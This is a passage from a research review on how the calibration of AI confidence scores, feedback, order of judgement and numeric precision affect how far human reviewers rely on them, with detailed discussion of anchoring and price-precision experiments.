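Here b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how strongly a person responds to differences in confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69. At those values, a person who sees a confidence score of 50% believes the AI has about a 65% chance of being right, and one who sees 80% believes it has about an 83% chance. Participants therefore began by thinking the AI was more likely to be right than its middling scores indicated.

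After each trial, the model adjusts b and w according to how surprising the outcome was. Suppose the AI is wrong after showing 80%. If the person learns at a rate of 0.1 (an invented figure), b falls from 0.60 to about 0.52 and w falls from 0.69 to about 0.58. The next time the person sees 80%, they believe the AI has a 79% chance of being right. The model predicted 75% of participants' judgements correctly, so it describes their behaviour reasonably well.

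The task made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the cases correctly, and participants had no opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's. By contrast, a loan officer may wait years to find out whether an applicant defaults, and will never find out whether the applicants the bank refused would have defaulted.

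Rounding may also have made learning easier, since there were only 11 possible scores and participants saw most of them several times. With two decimals, they would rarely have seen the same score twice. However, all participants saw rounded scores, so the experiment cannot show whether extra digits would have slowed their learning.

Feedback was much less successful in a second experiment by Li and colleagues, again with 126 people and the city photos. During a practice phase, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each photo and a summary of the AI's performance at the end. This time, 32 of 42 people with the underconfident AI and 31 of 42 with the overconfident one recognised the problem, far more than before.

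Participants with the overconfident AI recognised the problem and followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their overall results did not improve significantly. They seem to have concluded that the AI was unreliable, although its answers were still right 70% of the time and only the scores needed correcting. Participants with the well calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback without losing trust, which suggests that discovering the misleading scores, rather than receiving feedback, caused the distrust.

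The two papers do not necessarily conflict. In the dots experiment, people could succeed only by learning what the scores meant, and they had 50 trials to do so. In the photo experiment, they could always fall back on their own answer. Most real reviewers can do the same, so a warning that scores run high may lead many of them to ignore the AI when they should adjust for its bias.

### Whether to judge before or after seeing the score

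Reviewers who see a score first may look for evidence that supports it and never form their own opinion. One remedy is to make them record a judgement before they see the score. This takes more time, and it works only if people are willing to revise their first answer when the score is better than their own judgement.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, tested whether people predict re-arrest differently when they see an algorithm's prediction before making their own rather than after. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, they recruited 531 lay people online and drew 3,523 offender profiles from Pennsylvania court records. Participants practised on 14 profiles, learning after each whether the person had been re-arrested. For the remaining profiles, one group saw the algorithm's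 prediction immediately, while the other made a prediction first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise their own. Participants gave both a probability from 0% to 100% and a yes-or-no answer.

A key finding of *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* is that participants "do not anchor on the RAI's predictions" (RAI stands for risk assessment instrument). This conclusion rests on finding no clear differences in accuracy or error rates between the group that saw the prediction first and the group that saw it later. The comparison therefore measures only the additional effect of seeing the prediction first. Both groups saw it before their final answer, so it could have influenced both to a similar extent.

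Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data and disagreed. They compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's judgement and the AI's. They again distinguished between reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a reviewer gets 72 cases out of 100 right. An ideal decision-maker would get 80, or 79 if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the reviewer does. Of the eight-case difference between the reviewer and the ideal, one case is reliance loss and seven are discrimination loss.

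In this analysis, participants who judged first came closer to the right overall level of reliance. But their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so predicting first did not help them recognise when the AI's prediction was better than their own. These two effects may offset each other, leaving accuracy almost unchanged, which would explain why the original comparison found no clear difference.

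The reanalysis relies on inferring what participants who saw the prediction immediately would have decided alone, because they never recorded an independent judgement of the same profile. The ideal decision-maker's results also differed between the groups, so part of the advantage for judging first comes from measuring each group against a different standard. It seems that judging first may improve reliance a little, but there is no good evidence here that it leads to better predictions.

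*Beyond AI advice* argues for a more radical change, claiming in its full title that "independent aggregation boosts human-AI accuracy". If people and the AI judge separately and a fixed rule combines their answers, nobody has to decide how much weight to give a score. This avoids anchoring but takes the final decision away from the reviewer, which many organisations and laws would not accept.

The re-arrest study also shows why a shift in someone's estimate may not change their decision. Participants often predicted that a person would be re-arrested even when they thought the probability was well below 50%. A display that moves a reviewer's estimate from 40% to 43% might therefore leave the yes-or-no answer unchanged, or change it at a point the researcher did not expect.

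Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI more than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. If decimals made reviewers follow every score a little more often, the harm might be small in a task like that one. It would be greater if decimals made reviewers less likely to question the scores they should question.

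### Which influences are strongest

The best-supported finding is that people rely more on an AI's advice when its scores are higher. In the photo experiment, people adopted 40.5% of the AI's advice when its average confidence was 60% and 69.6% when it was 80%, although its accuracy was the same. Calibration is the next most important factor, because it largely determines whether following high scores and doubting low ones will help or harm. It has little influence of its own when reviewers can't tell how well calibrated the scores are.

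Feedback can produce large improvements, but the clearest evidence comes from a simple game with immediate answers. The order of steps has the weakest support of the four, because two analyses of the same data reached different conclusions. The results for time pressure and experience come from only 28 people, though they were experts doing a familiar task.

None of these experiments tested whether the number of digits matters.

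| Study | What participants saw from the AI | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Estimated percentage of tumour cells | AI or no AI, time limit or none |
| Li and colleagues | Percentage confidence score | Average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80% |
| Fregosi and colleagues | High, medium or low confidence in words | Confidence level, and right or wrong advice |
| *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* | Diagnosis, with probabilities in later stages | Amounts of explanation, high and low confidence |
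| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | Shades of green or one highlighted answer | Confidence shown or hidden, three classifiers |
| Li and Steyvers | Confidence to the nearest 10% | Four relations between confidence and accuracy |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Predicted risk of re-arrest | Prediction shown before or after a first judgement |

The photo experiment gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. When average confidence rose from 70% to 80%, adoption rose by 12.6 points. If adoption rises evenly with the score, replacing 73% with 73.28% should raise it by about a third of a point because the number is slightly higher. Any larger increase would suggest that reviewers were responding to the look of the decimals.

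An effect of extra digits could be hard to detect because adoption rates varied widely between participants (the standard deviation was about 20 points). An experiment with 42 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points, but it will usually miss a much smaller one. To detect a difference of 2 points with the same reliability, researchers would need about 1,700 people per group, or fewer if each person saw both kinds of display. A small experiment that finds no effect would therefore not show that extra digits are harmless.

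## Why people adjust less from a precise number

Most research on whether people adjust less from precise numbers than from round ones concerns prices. A buyer's offer tends to be closer to the asking price when that price is $249,800 than when it is $250,000. Janiszewski and Uy proposed the scale-granularity account to explain this in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008). On this account, people think on a finer scale after seeing a precise number, so they adjust in smaller steps and stop closer to it.

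### How small steps keep an estimate near the anchor

Suppose a shop sells a television for $5,000 and a shopper has to estimate what the shop paid for it. The round price leads the shopper to think in hundreds. The cost must be lower than the price, so the shopper moves down five steps of $100 and answers $4,500. Another shopper sees a price of $4,990, thinks in tens and also moves down five steps, but five steps of $10 lead only to $4,940. In both cases,

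adjustment = number of steps × size of each step

The shopper who saw the lower price gave the higher estimate, by $440.

A difference this large arises only if both shoppers take about the same number of steps. If they instead keep going until they reach a plausible figure, and both find anything up to $4,640 plausible, the shopper who thinks in hundreds stops at $4,600, and the one who thinks in tens stops at $4,640 after 35 steps. Step size still matters, because people taking large steps go past the first plausible figure, but the difference is always less than one large step.

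The stopping rule also determines whether the difference between the shoppers' answers grows when they have a stronger reason to adjust. If they take ten steps instead of five, they answer $4,000 and $4,890, and the difference grows from $440 to $890. If they stop at the first plausible figure, and the stronger reason lowers that figure to $4,140, they answer $4,100 and $4,140, and the difference stays at $40. Janiszewski and Uy predicted that the difference would grow.

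### The original studies

Janiszewski and Uy reported five studies, the fourth in two versions. *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)*, a detailed review of their paper by the research methods blog Replication Index, gives the sample sizes and test results. The F values compare the differences between groups with the variation within them. If there is no real effect, F is typically around 1.

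| Study | Data | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 students | Round anchor, or a precise one just above or just below it | F(2,40) = 10.94 |
| 2 | 85 students | Round or precise anchor, narrow or broad range of plausible values | F(1,81) = 22.23 for precision |
| 3 | 45 students | As before, plus a round anchor with information that made it more credible | F(2,42) = 23.07 |
| 4a | 59 participants | Round or precise anchor, weak or strong reason to adjust | F(1,55) = 6.88 for the interaction |
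| 4b | 149 participants | The same, with a less direct way of varying the reason | F(1,145) = 4.01 for the interaction |
| 5 | 12,581 home sales | Precision of the list price | F(1,12577) = 23.88 |

*Precision in a Seller's Market* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the scenarios, in which participants imagined buying a plasma television and estimated what it had cost the retailer. They read that the cost was lower than either $4,988 or $5,000, and those given $4,988 made estimates closer to the figure they had read. Study 1 used precise figures both above and below the round one, so a slightly higher or lower starting point can't alone explain its result. But each group had only about 14 students.

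Study 3 addressed the objection that people may feel free to ignore a round price because they think it is a rough guess. Participants stayed closer to the precise anchor even when they had information that made the round one credible, F(1,42) = 20.80. This is evidence against the objection, but a test with 45 students is not decisive. Mediation tests in *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) favour the rival view that people read precision as a sign of competence.

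Study 4a tested the prediction about stronger reasons to adjust. In the weak version of the television scenario, participants read that the cost would be only slightly less than $5,000. The strong version replaced this hint with a plain request for an estimate. The difference in adjustment between round and precise anchors grew from 0.53 in the weak version to 1.02 in the strong version (apparently in standardised units). This interaction between the anchor's precision and the strength of the reason to adjust most directly supports the idea that people adjust by counting steps.

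Janiszewski and Uy found that Florida homes with more precise list prices sold for more, after allowing for the list price itself. The data can't show that precision caused this, because sellers chose their own prices. A seller who asks for $249,800 may have had the home valued more carefully, have a better agent or be less willing to bargain, and any of these could raise the final price. The analysis also left out homes that sold above the list price. The relationship was also weak. The F value implies that precision accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in sale prices that the list price left unexplained.

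### What the replication found

In a large project published in 2015, psychologists tried to reproduce about a hundred papers, including this one. Only 36% of the attempts to reproduce a significant result succeeded. For this paper, the replicators tested 120 people in a dining hall, using round or precise anchors and giving a weak or strong reason to adjust.

People again adjusted less from precise anchors, F(1,116) = 6.28, and they adjusted more when they had a stronger reason to, F(1,116) = 71.06. The earlier interaction between these two factors did not replicate (F < 1).

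The project counted this as a success. In its data, hosted on the software site R-universe, the finding under test is "increased anchor precision leads to decreased adjustment by participants", and the replication did find this effect. But the original result listed beside it, F(1,55) = 6.88, is the interaction. Replication Index therefore calls the success a coding mistake, since the project compared an interaction in the original with a main effect in the replication. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also records a success but notes no evidence of the interaction.

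The replication supports the claim that people adjust less from a precise number, but not the explanation that they adjust in a certain number of steps and that each step is smaller after a precise number. The claim is more useful to a bank deciding how to display its scores, but the bank needs the explanation to judge whether a result about televisions applies to percentages.

The sources also disagree about which study the replicators repeated. FORRT lists the replication under a title that names Study 4b, but Replication Index says the replicators chose Study 4a because it varied motivation more directly. The project's data support 4a, since F(1,55) = 6.88 with 59 participants is the result of that study. The label "4b" is probably a mistake, and it matters little here because both studies reported an interaction.

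A small sample does not easily explain the missing interaction in the replication. By the project's calculation, 107 participants would have given a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Study 4a. The interaction could still exist but be much smaller than in that study. It accounted for about 11% of the relevant variation in Study 4a, 3% in Study 4b and less than 1% in the replication.

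The effect of precision itself was also smaller in the replication. The original paper gave no overall test of this effect for Study 4a, but its separate results for weak and strong reasons to adjust imply an F value of about 69. Relative to the spread of people's answers, the replication's effect was roughly a fifth as large, provided both analyses combined the scenarios in the same way. If people stop adjusting at the first plausible figure, one would expect a smaller effect that doesn't grow with the strength of the reason to adjust. The replication may therefore be stronger evidence against the idea that people adjust by a fixed number of steps than against the idea that they use a finer scale for precise numbers.

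### A larger test with house prices

Leib and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and tested the precision effect with far more people. They recruited 1,809 participants online, paid them up to 25 cents each, and asked them to make offers for three imaginary apartments priced at around $150,000, $250,000 and $350,000. In half the scenarios, buyers in the market usually offered less than the asking price, and in the other half they usually offered more. The table shows averages across the three apartments.

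| Usual offers | Average asking price | Average offer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below asking price | $250,000 (round) | $209,313 | $40,687 below |
| Below asking price | $249,800 | $217,363 | $32,437 below |
| Below asking price | $250,200 | $216,527 | $33,673 below |
| Above asking price | $250,000 (round) | $256,582 | $6,582 above |
| Above asking price | $249,800 | $250,663 | $863 above |
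| Above asking price | $250,200 | $252,780 | $2,580 above |

Offers stayed closer to the asking price when it was precise, whether they were above or below it. This makes it hard to argue that a precise price simply makes an apartment seem more valuable, which should have raised offers in both markets.

Participants also gave slightly less round offers in response to precise prices. On average, zeros at the end made up 56% of an offer's digits after precise prices and 62% after round prices, a difference of about a third of a zero in a six-digit offer. In an exploratory analysis, the roundness of the offers statistically accounted for about 70% of the effect of precision on distance.

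That fits the scale-granularity account, but some of the offers may be precise because buyers stayed near a precise asking price, for whatever reason, rather than because they were thinking on a finer scale. A buyer who simply accepts a price of $249,800 makes a precise offer, while one who accepts $250,000 makes a round offer, even though both match the asking price.

Leib and colleagues also analysed home sales in Amsterdam in 2017, when 71% of homes sold above the asking price. Among those homes, each extra zero at the end of the asking price was associated with a 0.6% higher selling price, or about €2,099. This is the opposite of the Florida result, as the theory predicts for a market where buyers bid upwards. Sellers chose their own asking prices, so the data can't prove a cause, but the idea that people with precise prices have better homes can't by itself explain both results.

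Leib and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper with a meta-analysis of precise prices. Larger published meta-analyses cover related questions. For example, *A meta-analysis on the effects of just-below versus round prices* (Troll, 2023) combined 69 studies and found that prices such as $9.99 slightly increase purchases compared with $10.00. But people may buy at $9.99 because it looks cheaper, so that result doesn't measure how precision affects estimates.

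### Whether people adjust in steps at all

The scale-granularity account assumes that people start from the anchor and move towards an answer in steps. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested a consequence of this assumption in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. If people move in one direction and each step takes time, those with less time should take fewer steps and end up closer to the anchor, but none of the studies showed this.

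In two studies, time pressure did not reliably increase the effect of anchors, the figures people see before making an estimate. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was about twice or half the true length. A time limit cut the median time for the task from 266 to 124 seconds. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, but the difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance. In the second, 368 people answered questions such as how fast a house cat can run. The anchors had a large effect, and the time limit reduced the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds without reliably increasing that effect.

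The other two studies used different response formats, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. In one, 60 people chose between two possible counts of letters on a screen. Neither the anchor nor the time limit had a reliable effect, though the sample was smaller than the planned 100. In the other, 290 people marked the distance between cities on a line from 0 to 1,300 km, and the effect reversed. For cities 411 km apart, average estimates were 609 to 650 km after a low anchor and 415 to 453 km after a high one.

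Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current model of one-directional adjustment.

None of these studies compared round with precise anchors, so they do not cast doubt on the precision effect. They do weaken the smaller-steps explanation, which depends on people adjusting in steps. Supporters of the theory could reply that people under pressure take the same steps faster, or finish adjusting within a second or two. Leib and colleagues also cite an experiment that gives the theory some support. People reported each step they took when making a counteroffer, and those steps were smaller after a precise price. But asking people to report steps may lead them to think in steps when they otherwise wouldn't. The pathologists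 in *Stuck on Suggestions* did give the AI more weight under time pressure, but people in a hurry may defer to a suggestion without adjusting from it.

Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may move back and forth before settling on an answer. A precise number could still lead to smaller movements, but predicting where people stop would require knowing when they turn back. A simpler possibility is that people consider separate candidate answers instead of moving along the scale. After seeing $5,000, they might consider $4,500 and $4,000, while after seeing $4,988 they might consider $4,950 and $4,900. Under this explanation, a precise number still makes people use a finer scale, but they don't adjust in steps, which would explain why time pressure made no difference.

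Researchers haven't agreed on why ordinary anchoring happens either. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) compared several explanations in two experiments with 2,121 people and found the most support for selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor brings to mind information consistent with it. A high asking price, for instance, might make a buyer think of the spacious garden. But Röseler and colleagues think other experiments have already refuted that theory. There is therefore better evidence for the effect of precise numbers than for any account of the mental process behind it.

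### From prices to percentages

If precision works the same way for AI scores, reviewers should adjust less from 73.28% than from 70%, whether they think the score is too high or too low. Their own estimates should also be less round. The effect may increase with each digit. Loschelder and colleagues cite earlier work in which an offer of €121.63 was a stronger anchor than €125, which was stronger than €120.

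But simply counting steps gives odd results on a percentage scale. Suppose a reviewer takes five steps, each equal to one unit in the last digit the score seems to use.

| Displayed score | Step | Five steps down | Five steps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 points | 20% | Reaches 100% after three |
| 73% | 1 point | 68% | 78% |
| 73.28% | 0.01 points | 73.23% | 73.33% |

Smaller steps may not explain why people adjust less from a precise percentage, because people already have familiar units for percentages. About three quarters of the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied were multiples of five. Suppose a bank refuses applicants above 72%. An officer who moves down from 73% in five steps of one point would end up below the cutoff, while one who moves down from 73.28% in five steps of 0.01 points would stay above it, at 73.23%. It's hard to believe that anyone who disagrees with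 73.28% would settle on 73.23%. If officers think in fives whatever the screen shows, the decimals can't influence them by making their steps smaller.

The ends of the scale also limit how far a reviewer can adjust. A reviewer can raise a score of 97% by at most three points, so taking larger steps can make little difference in that direction. Prices have no such upper limit. The reversed result with city distances is another reason for caution, since a reviewer who drags a slider between 0 and 100 may respond differently from one who types a number. But that study also marked the anchor on the line and told people which side of it the answer was on, so the ends of the scale may not have caused the reversal.

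Participants in the price experiments usually knew in which direction to adjust. The shop must have paid less than it charged, and buyers usually offered less than the asking price in some markets and more in others. A risk score doesn't show the direction, so a loan officer may have no reason to adjust a score of 73% unless something in the file suggests that it is too high or too low. If the officer doesn't adjust it at all, the size of the steps doesn't matter.

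Reviewers also see many scores in the same format. A price of $5,000 looks round on its own, but 70% looks like any other whole percentage on a screen that shows 68%, 73% and 81% for other applicants. Reviewers may learn how fine the scale is from the whole list, and they would then adjust in steps of the same size from 70% as from 73%. To test this, researchers would have to change the format of all the scores that a person sees.

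The theory could predict the opposite effect when reviewers make their own estimate first. An officer who starts at 40% and then sees a higher score may work upwards from 40% instead of downwards from the score. If a precise score makes the officer's steps smaller, five steps will cover less of the distance to the score, and the officer will give it less weight. Researchers who test decimals should therefore separate reviewers who see the score first from those who judge the case first.

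## Precise numbers as a sign of confidence and competence

According to the competence account, people read a precise number as a sign that its source is confident and knows the matter. A loan officer may give 73.28% more weight than 70% because they assume nobody would state a risk so exactly without good evidence. The officer doesn't have to think in hundredths of a percentage point to do this. Because the account doesn't require people to adjust in steps, the main objections to the scale-granularity account don't apply to it. It also applies to percentages as easily as to prices.

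### Why detail suggests knowledge

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people interpret what others say by assuming they are trying to cooperate. Cooperative speakers follow four maxims: they say what is relevant, make it easy to understand, give as much information as the listener needs but no more, and say only what they know to be true. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) applied these maxims to numbers in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*. A friend driving from another city who promises to arrive in two hours can turn up half an hour late without having misled anyone. If the friend had said "115 minutes", the same delay would be worrying, because a cooperative speaker would only be that exact with good reason.

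A listener who reasons this way should move further towards a precise number than a round one. Suppose the officer assumes that a score of 70% is typically as far off as the officer's own estimates, but that a system reporting 73.28% makes errors half as large. The best weight to put on the score then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An officer who started at 40% would end at 55% after seeing 70%, but at about 67% after seeing 73.28%. Less than 2 points of that 12-point difference come from the higher score. The officer's only mistake is assuming that more digits mean smaller errors, which is false if both screens run the same model.

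The assumption that precise numbers signal confidence and competence is often right when the source is a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision also carried information that people's explicit confidence ratings did not. *How and Why Precise Anchors Distinctly Affect Anchor Recipients and Senders* reports three experiments in which people who made more precise first offers chose less extreme ones, so a buyer has some reason to think a precise price is less inflated. The same assumption can mislead a reviewer whose software gives every number to two decimal places.

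### When people distrust the source

Zhang and Schwarz first tested whether finer units make an estimate seem more exact. They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". Most of the difference came from the latest dates, presumably because people know that projects tend to overrun.

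If people infer precision because they assume the speaker is cooperative, the effect should disappear when they doubt the speaker's knowledge or honesty. In a second study, 128 people read that a carmaker would launch a new car in "2 years" or "104 weeks". The news came either from the company's chief research officer, who was known for good planning, or from a rumour on a fan website. Participants then estimated how long any delay to the launch would be.

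| Source | Expected delay after "2 years" | Expected delay after "104 weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Chief research officer | 17.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Fan website | 17.4 months | 13.8 months |

The difference for the website went in the same direction but was not statistically significant, and the evidence that the source changed the effect was weak on this measure (p = 0.08). That evidence was stronger when participants rated the chance of an on-time launch from 1 to 7. The finer unit raised the rating from 3.3 to 4.0 when the research officer was the source and lowered it from 3.4 to 2.8 when the website was, although neither change was significant by itself.

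A third study varied the apparent honesty of a power company that promised to restore electricity within "4 days" or "96 hours". When the company had a reputation for being trustworthy, participants who read "96 hours" estimated a 49% chance that it would finish in the last 24 hours before the deadline, compared with 26% for those who read "4 days". The unit made no reliable difference when the company had a record of falsifying its financial reports. This pattern matches the prediction from Grice's maxims, but the study had only 65 participants in four groups.

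Finer units can also change a decision when they move an estimate across a threshold. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to choose a GPS device to rent for a 90-minute hike, during which they would need it the whole time. The cheaper device was chosen by 57% when its battery life was given as "up to 120 minutes", but by only 26% when it was given as "up to 2 hours". Estimates from 36 other people suggest that this was because they expected the battery to last 106 minutes when they read "up to 120 minutes", but 89 minutes, one minute too short for the hike, when they read "up to 2 hours".

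All these studies changed the unit, whereas a bank that replaces 70% with 73.28% keeps the unit and adds digits. One of the studies included a comparison closer to the bank's. Among 267 people who imagined waiting for a car repair, the window between best and worst cases was 24.8 days after an estimate of "1 month", 20.6 days after "30 days" and 20.3 days after "31 days". Changing 30 days to the less round 31 made practically no difference. Perhaps 30 days doesn't sound rounded, but the result is a reason not to assume that extra digits have exactly the same effect as finer units.

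### Confidence and the choice of an adviser

*Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) tested whether the number of digits in an answer affects how confident the person giving it seems. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, participants read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, such as 20.85 miles or 21 miles, and judged those people to be more confident when their answers had more digits.

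The second experiment tested whether this impression affects whom people listen to. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items using audience suggestions such as $60 or $63. They then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, and preferred those who had made precise suggestions.

Participants in the game chose an adviser, which is different from giving one piece of advice more weight. Their task was more like a bank's choice between two suppliers' software than the work of an officer who must use whatever the bank bought. They could also compare advisers who gave precise numbers with advisers who gave round ones, while a reviewer normally sees every score in the same format.

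Good evidence links the apparent quality of advice to the weight people give it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Of the characteristics they examined, the only independent predictor of how much weight people gave advice was information suggesting that the advice was good. If precise numbers make advice look better, people will probably give it more weight.

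### When experienced buyers see too many digits

People who know a field may take excessive detail as a sign of ignorance. Under the competence account, precision can therefore backfire with them, while the scale-granularity account predicts that each extra digit will keep buyers closer to the price, whatever their experience. Loschelder and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 1,320 people, after excluding 65 who had guessed that the research was about anchoring.

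The participants in the first experiment were 230 amateurs and 223 German estate agents with an average of 17 years in the job. Everyone saw the same detailed listing for a house except for the price, which had between two and eight precise digits. The round version was €980,000, and the most precise versions were €978,781.63 and €981,218.37. Participants made a counteroffer and stated the most they would pay.

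Amateurs were willing to pay about €29,500 more for each additional digit. For the agents, a curve fitted better. With d as the number of precise digits, and amounts in thousands of euros, it was

maximum price = 481.03 + 101.30d − 10.55d²

The curve peaks where d = 101.30 / (2 × 10.55), or about 4.8 digits. The table gives the values on the fitted lines.

| Precise digits | Example | Amateurs would pay | Agents would pay |
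|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €980,000 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| 5 | €978,790 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| 8 | €978,781.63 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

The effect on amateurs looks implausibly large. Two additional digits raised their maximum by about 10%, whereas a similar change raised offers by less than 4% in the much larger experiment by Leib and colleagues. The exact position of the agents' peak is also uncertain, since it depends on two imprecisely estimated coefficients. The difference in curvature between the agents' results and the amateurs' was not quite significant in this experiment (p = 0.067).

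The second experiment gave similar results. The most that amateurs would pay for a diamond necklace listed at around €180,000 rose with each additional precise digit in the listed price. For 207 goldsmiths and jewellers, the maximum rose and then fell, peaking at about 5.1 digits by the same calculation. The difference in curvature between the two groups again fell short of significance (p = 0.083), but it was significant when Loschelder and colleagues pooled all five experiments (p < 0.001).

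A fitted curve can also turn downwards when people's responses only level off, so direct comparisons between moderate and high precision are more convincing. In the third experiment, 150 estate agents imagined buying a chemical plant. The most they would pay averaged €19.6 million when the seller asked for €26,000,000, €22.0 million when the seller asked for €25,750,000, and €19.9 million when the seller asked for €25,748,637. None of the asking prices included cents, so cents alone can't explain the drop. The reported statistics imply that only 83 of the 142 agents in the analysis stated a maximum price, but all 142 made counteroffers, and the counteroffers followed the same pattern.

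### Did competence cause the difference?

Participants also rated the seller's competence. Loschelder and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a third variable, in this case rated competence. The analysis multiplies how much an extra digit changes the competence rating by how much more people will pay for each additional point of rated competence, with the number of digits held constant.

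For the amateurs in the first experiment, the effect through competence ratings was about €14,000 per digit (95% interval €6,000 to €23,600), nearly half of the total effect. Competence ratings also accounted for about half of the curvature in the agents' results. To test scale granularity, the researchers counted the precise digits in each participant's counteroffer. Granularity contributed practically nothing, and the result was similar in all five experiments.

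These analyses can't establish that perceived competence made people pay more, because the researchers randomly assigned prices but not opinions of the seller. Someone who loved the house might have been willing to pay more and thought better of the seller as a result. The ratings make this problem worse because two of the four statements were "The seller knows the property's adequate value" and "The seller proposed a fair price", and anyone willing to pay close to the asking price would naturally agree with both.

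The test of scale granularity has a different weakness. A buyer might think in steps of €1,000 and still offer a round €900,000, so counting digits would miss the finer scale. Leib and colleagues also used the roundness of offers, and in their data it accounted for about 70% of the precision effect. Two similar analyses thus support opposite explanations, and neither is strong evidence without an experiment that directly changes the proposed cause.

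Loschelder and colleagues gave some sellers a reason for their exact price. In the fourth experiment, 85 car mechanics and 94 car salespeople considered buying a used Peugeot. The two groups had worked with cars for about equally long, but the salespeople negotiated about 134 sales a year and the mechanics about 5. Some participants read that the seller had started from an expert's appraisal and corrected it for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. In the fifth experiment, 171 recruitment professionals answered questions about a job candidate's salary demand. Some candidates justified the demand with a salary analysis adjusted for grades, qualifications and internships.

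| First offer | Mechanics would pay | Salespeople would pay | Recruiters would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision (€28,000 or €48,000) | €21,875 | €22,447 | €41,700 |
| Moderate precision (such as €27,830 or €47,850) | €23,285 | €23,931 | €43,393 |
| High precision (such as €27,837.63 or €47,842.87) | €23,586 | €20,929 | €42,016 |
| High precision with a reason | €24,222 | €23,350 | €43,325 |

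Highly precise offers made without a reason backfired with the salespeople and recruiters but not with the mechanics. When the offers came with a reason, both groups of negotiators responded about as they did to moderately precise offers. Giving a reason also raised competence ratings by nearly a point on a seven-point scale.

However, the seller's reason, an appraisal and several inspections, was also evidence about the car, so it could justify a higher price even from someone who seemed incompetent. The fourth experiment can't rule this out, since no seller gave a reason for a less precise price. In the fifth, candidates gave reasons at all three levels of precision. A reason raised what recruiters would pay by about €700 after a round demand and €1,300 after a highly precise one, but lowered it by about €800 after a moderately precise one. This suggests that the effect of a reason depended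 on precision, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.079).

People can also interpret a forecaster's confidence in opposite ways. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who did poorly on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify it. The study varied forecasters' confidence, not the number of digits they used, but it makes it more plausible that a single cue can impress some people and put others off.

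### Which kind of experience matters

Estate agents know how to bargain and what houses cost, and either kind of knowledge could make them suspicious of a price given to the cent. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (2019) separated the two in a preregistered field experiment in which 400 professional estate agents negotiated over either a house, which they knew how to price, or a motor yacht, which was outside their field. Too much precision backfired in both cases. Mediation analysis again suggested that this was because of how competent the agents thought the other side was.

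People therefore don't seem to need to know the right price to be sceptical of a very precise one. The agents in the chemical plant experiment were also outside their field, while the mechanics knew cars well and still responded favourably to the most precise price. The sceptical groups all had practice in dealing with offers, which would have taught them how exact an opening price usually is. The yacht experiment tested only estate agents, so it can't show by itself that negotiating experience causes the scepticism.

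If the same distinction holds for risk scores, a loan officer's knowledge of lending may not stop them from being impressed by decimals. They would need to know how accurate the scores usually are, or at least how finely similar systems report them. Some banks teach this and others don't, so "expert reviewer" is too broad a category to predict who will discount the extra digits.

Experience might still weaken anchoring in general, but the evidence is mixed. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* notes that earlier studies found experts to be less, equally or more susceptible than novices. It varied people's expertise before they did a perceptual estimation task and, according to its full title, expertise reduces susceptibility. Like most anchoring research, it did not test the effect of the number of digits in the anchor.

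### Advice from someone with nothing to sell

A buyer has to ask whether a seller's precise price reflects knowledge or tactics, because their interests differ. An adviser with no stake in the outcome is a closer match for a risk score. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment with 195 people. It tested the predictions that people would follow advice more as it became more precise and that overly precise advice would backfire.

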